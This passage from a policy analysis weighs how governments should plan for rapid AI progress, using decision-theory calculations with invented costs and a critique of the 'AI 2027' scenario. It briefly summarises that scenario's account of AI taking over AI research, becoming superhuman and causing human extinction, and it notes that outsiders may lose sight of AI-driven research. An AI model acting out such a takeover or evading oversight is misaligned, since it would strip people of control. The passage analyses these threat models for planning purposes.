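| Strict limits | 8 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

If the government's researchers study only slow and steady progress, waiting looks best, with a maximum regret of 2. If they also study rapid progress, building testing capacity looks best, with a maximum regret of 4. The researchers could have analyzed the slower scenarios correctly and left out rapid progress only because their client wanted advice about the next budget.

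The result depends on the costs used. If waiting cost less than 8 under rapid progress, it would be the best choice in both cases. If testing capacity cost 1 instead of 3 under slow progress, it would be the best choice in both cases, so leaving out the rapid scenario would do no harm. If testing capacity were almost useless under rapid progress, with a cost above 12, the government should choose strict limits once it considers all three scenarios.

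This method also ignores how likely each scenario is. That is useful when nobody can agree on the probabilities, but it means a researcher could change the decision by adding an even more frightening scenario, however unlikely. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that a government that thinks only about the worst case can justify almost any precaution.

Suppose instead that the government gives rapid progress a probability of p and splits the rest equally between slow and steady progress. The average costs are then:

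- waiting: 1.5 + 18.5p
- building testing capacity: 2 + 6p
- strict limits: 6.5 − 2.5p

Testing capacity has the lowest average cost whenever p, the chance of rapid progress, is between 4 and about 53 percent. Two ministers who put that chance at 10 and 50 percent would disagree strongly about AI, but both should still choose testing capacity.

### Vivid scenarios and *AI 2027*

Studying a fast scenario can also lead people to overestimate its likelihood. A detailed story often seems more likely than a simple one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would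 then suspend relations. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, although its scenario required both an invasion and the suspension of relations.

Readers can easily overestimate how likely a detailed scenario like *AI 2027* is. It describes month by month how AI takes over AI research and becomes vastly superhuman, and in one of its two endings, humanity goes extinct. If a story like this depends on six steps, each with an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only about a 26 percent chance of happening.

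The scenario reached senior politicians, including Vice President JD Vance, who said in May 2025 that he had read it. There is little sign that he overreacted, since in September 2026 he called the AI companies' request for regulation a Trojan horse. But he is only one reader, and he may have worried more about AI than his policies suggest.

Critics mostly attacked the scenario's date. The forum writer titotal examined the forecasting model behind it, in which each doubling of METR's time horizon might take 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, all the later ones together take 4 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + ...), or 36 months. The time horizon would therefore become infinite after 40 months, whether it started at one minute or one hour. This is a serious flaw, because the forecast then depends much more on the assumed curve than on how good AI is today.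 The forecasters published a new model in December 2025.

By then Kokotajlo had moved his own estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, according to Sarma and colleagues. They praise him for responding to evidence and think the three-year difference matters little in practice, but it could matter a great deal to an agency that needs two years to hire and train its testers.

Even if the date was wrong, the scenario may still be useful for contingency planning. For example, it can help an official notice that nobody outside an AI company may know when AI has started to do most of the company's research, which would be just as much of a problem in 2032.

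With the invented costs above, overestimating the chance of rapid progress can cost as much as ignoring it. If the true chance is 20 percent, a government that ignores the possibility will wait, at an average cost of 5.2. A government that puts the chance at 60 percent because it has read too many vivid scenarios will choose strict limits, at an average cost of 6. Testing capacity would have cost 3.2. But if the true chance is 40 percent, waiting costs 8.9 and strict limits cost 5.5, so ignoring rapid progress is the worse mistake.

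GO-Science tries to prevent overconfidence by stating that its scenarios are not predictions and that their likelihood is outside the report's scope. But a reader who sees five scenarios of similar length may assume that each has a one in five chance. A rough probability range for each level of capability, even one as wide as 5 to 30 percent, might prevent this. GO-Science could ask the experts who already attend its workshops for these ranges and publish their disagreements too.

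### Since the summer of 2026

Nobody seems to have measured whether policy research has covered rapid progress more since the summer of 2026. GO-Science published its new scenarios on 15 June, so they are better evidence of what British officials were already studying than of any later change.

The most relevant work since then, such as the IST survey and METR's latest evaluations, has mostly measured people's opinions or present AI systems. Both would help someone write a scenario about rapid progress, but neither sets out what a labour ministry or tax office should do if it happens. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force is not due to report until February 2027.

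Counting 400 think-tank reports, half from the year before June 2026 and half from the year after, could also settle this question. Samples of that size would probably reveal an increase from 20 to 30 percent of reports, but not one from 20 to 24 percent.
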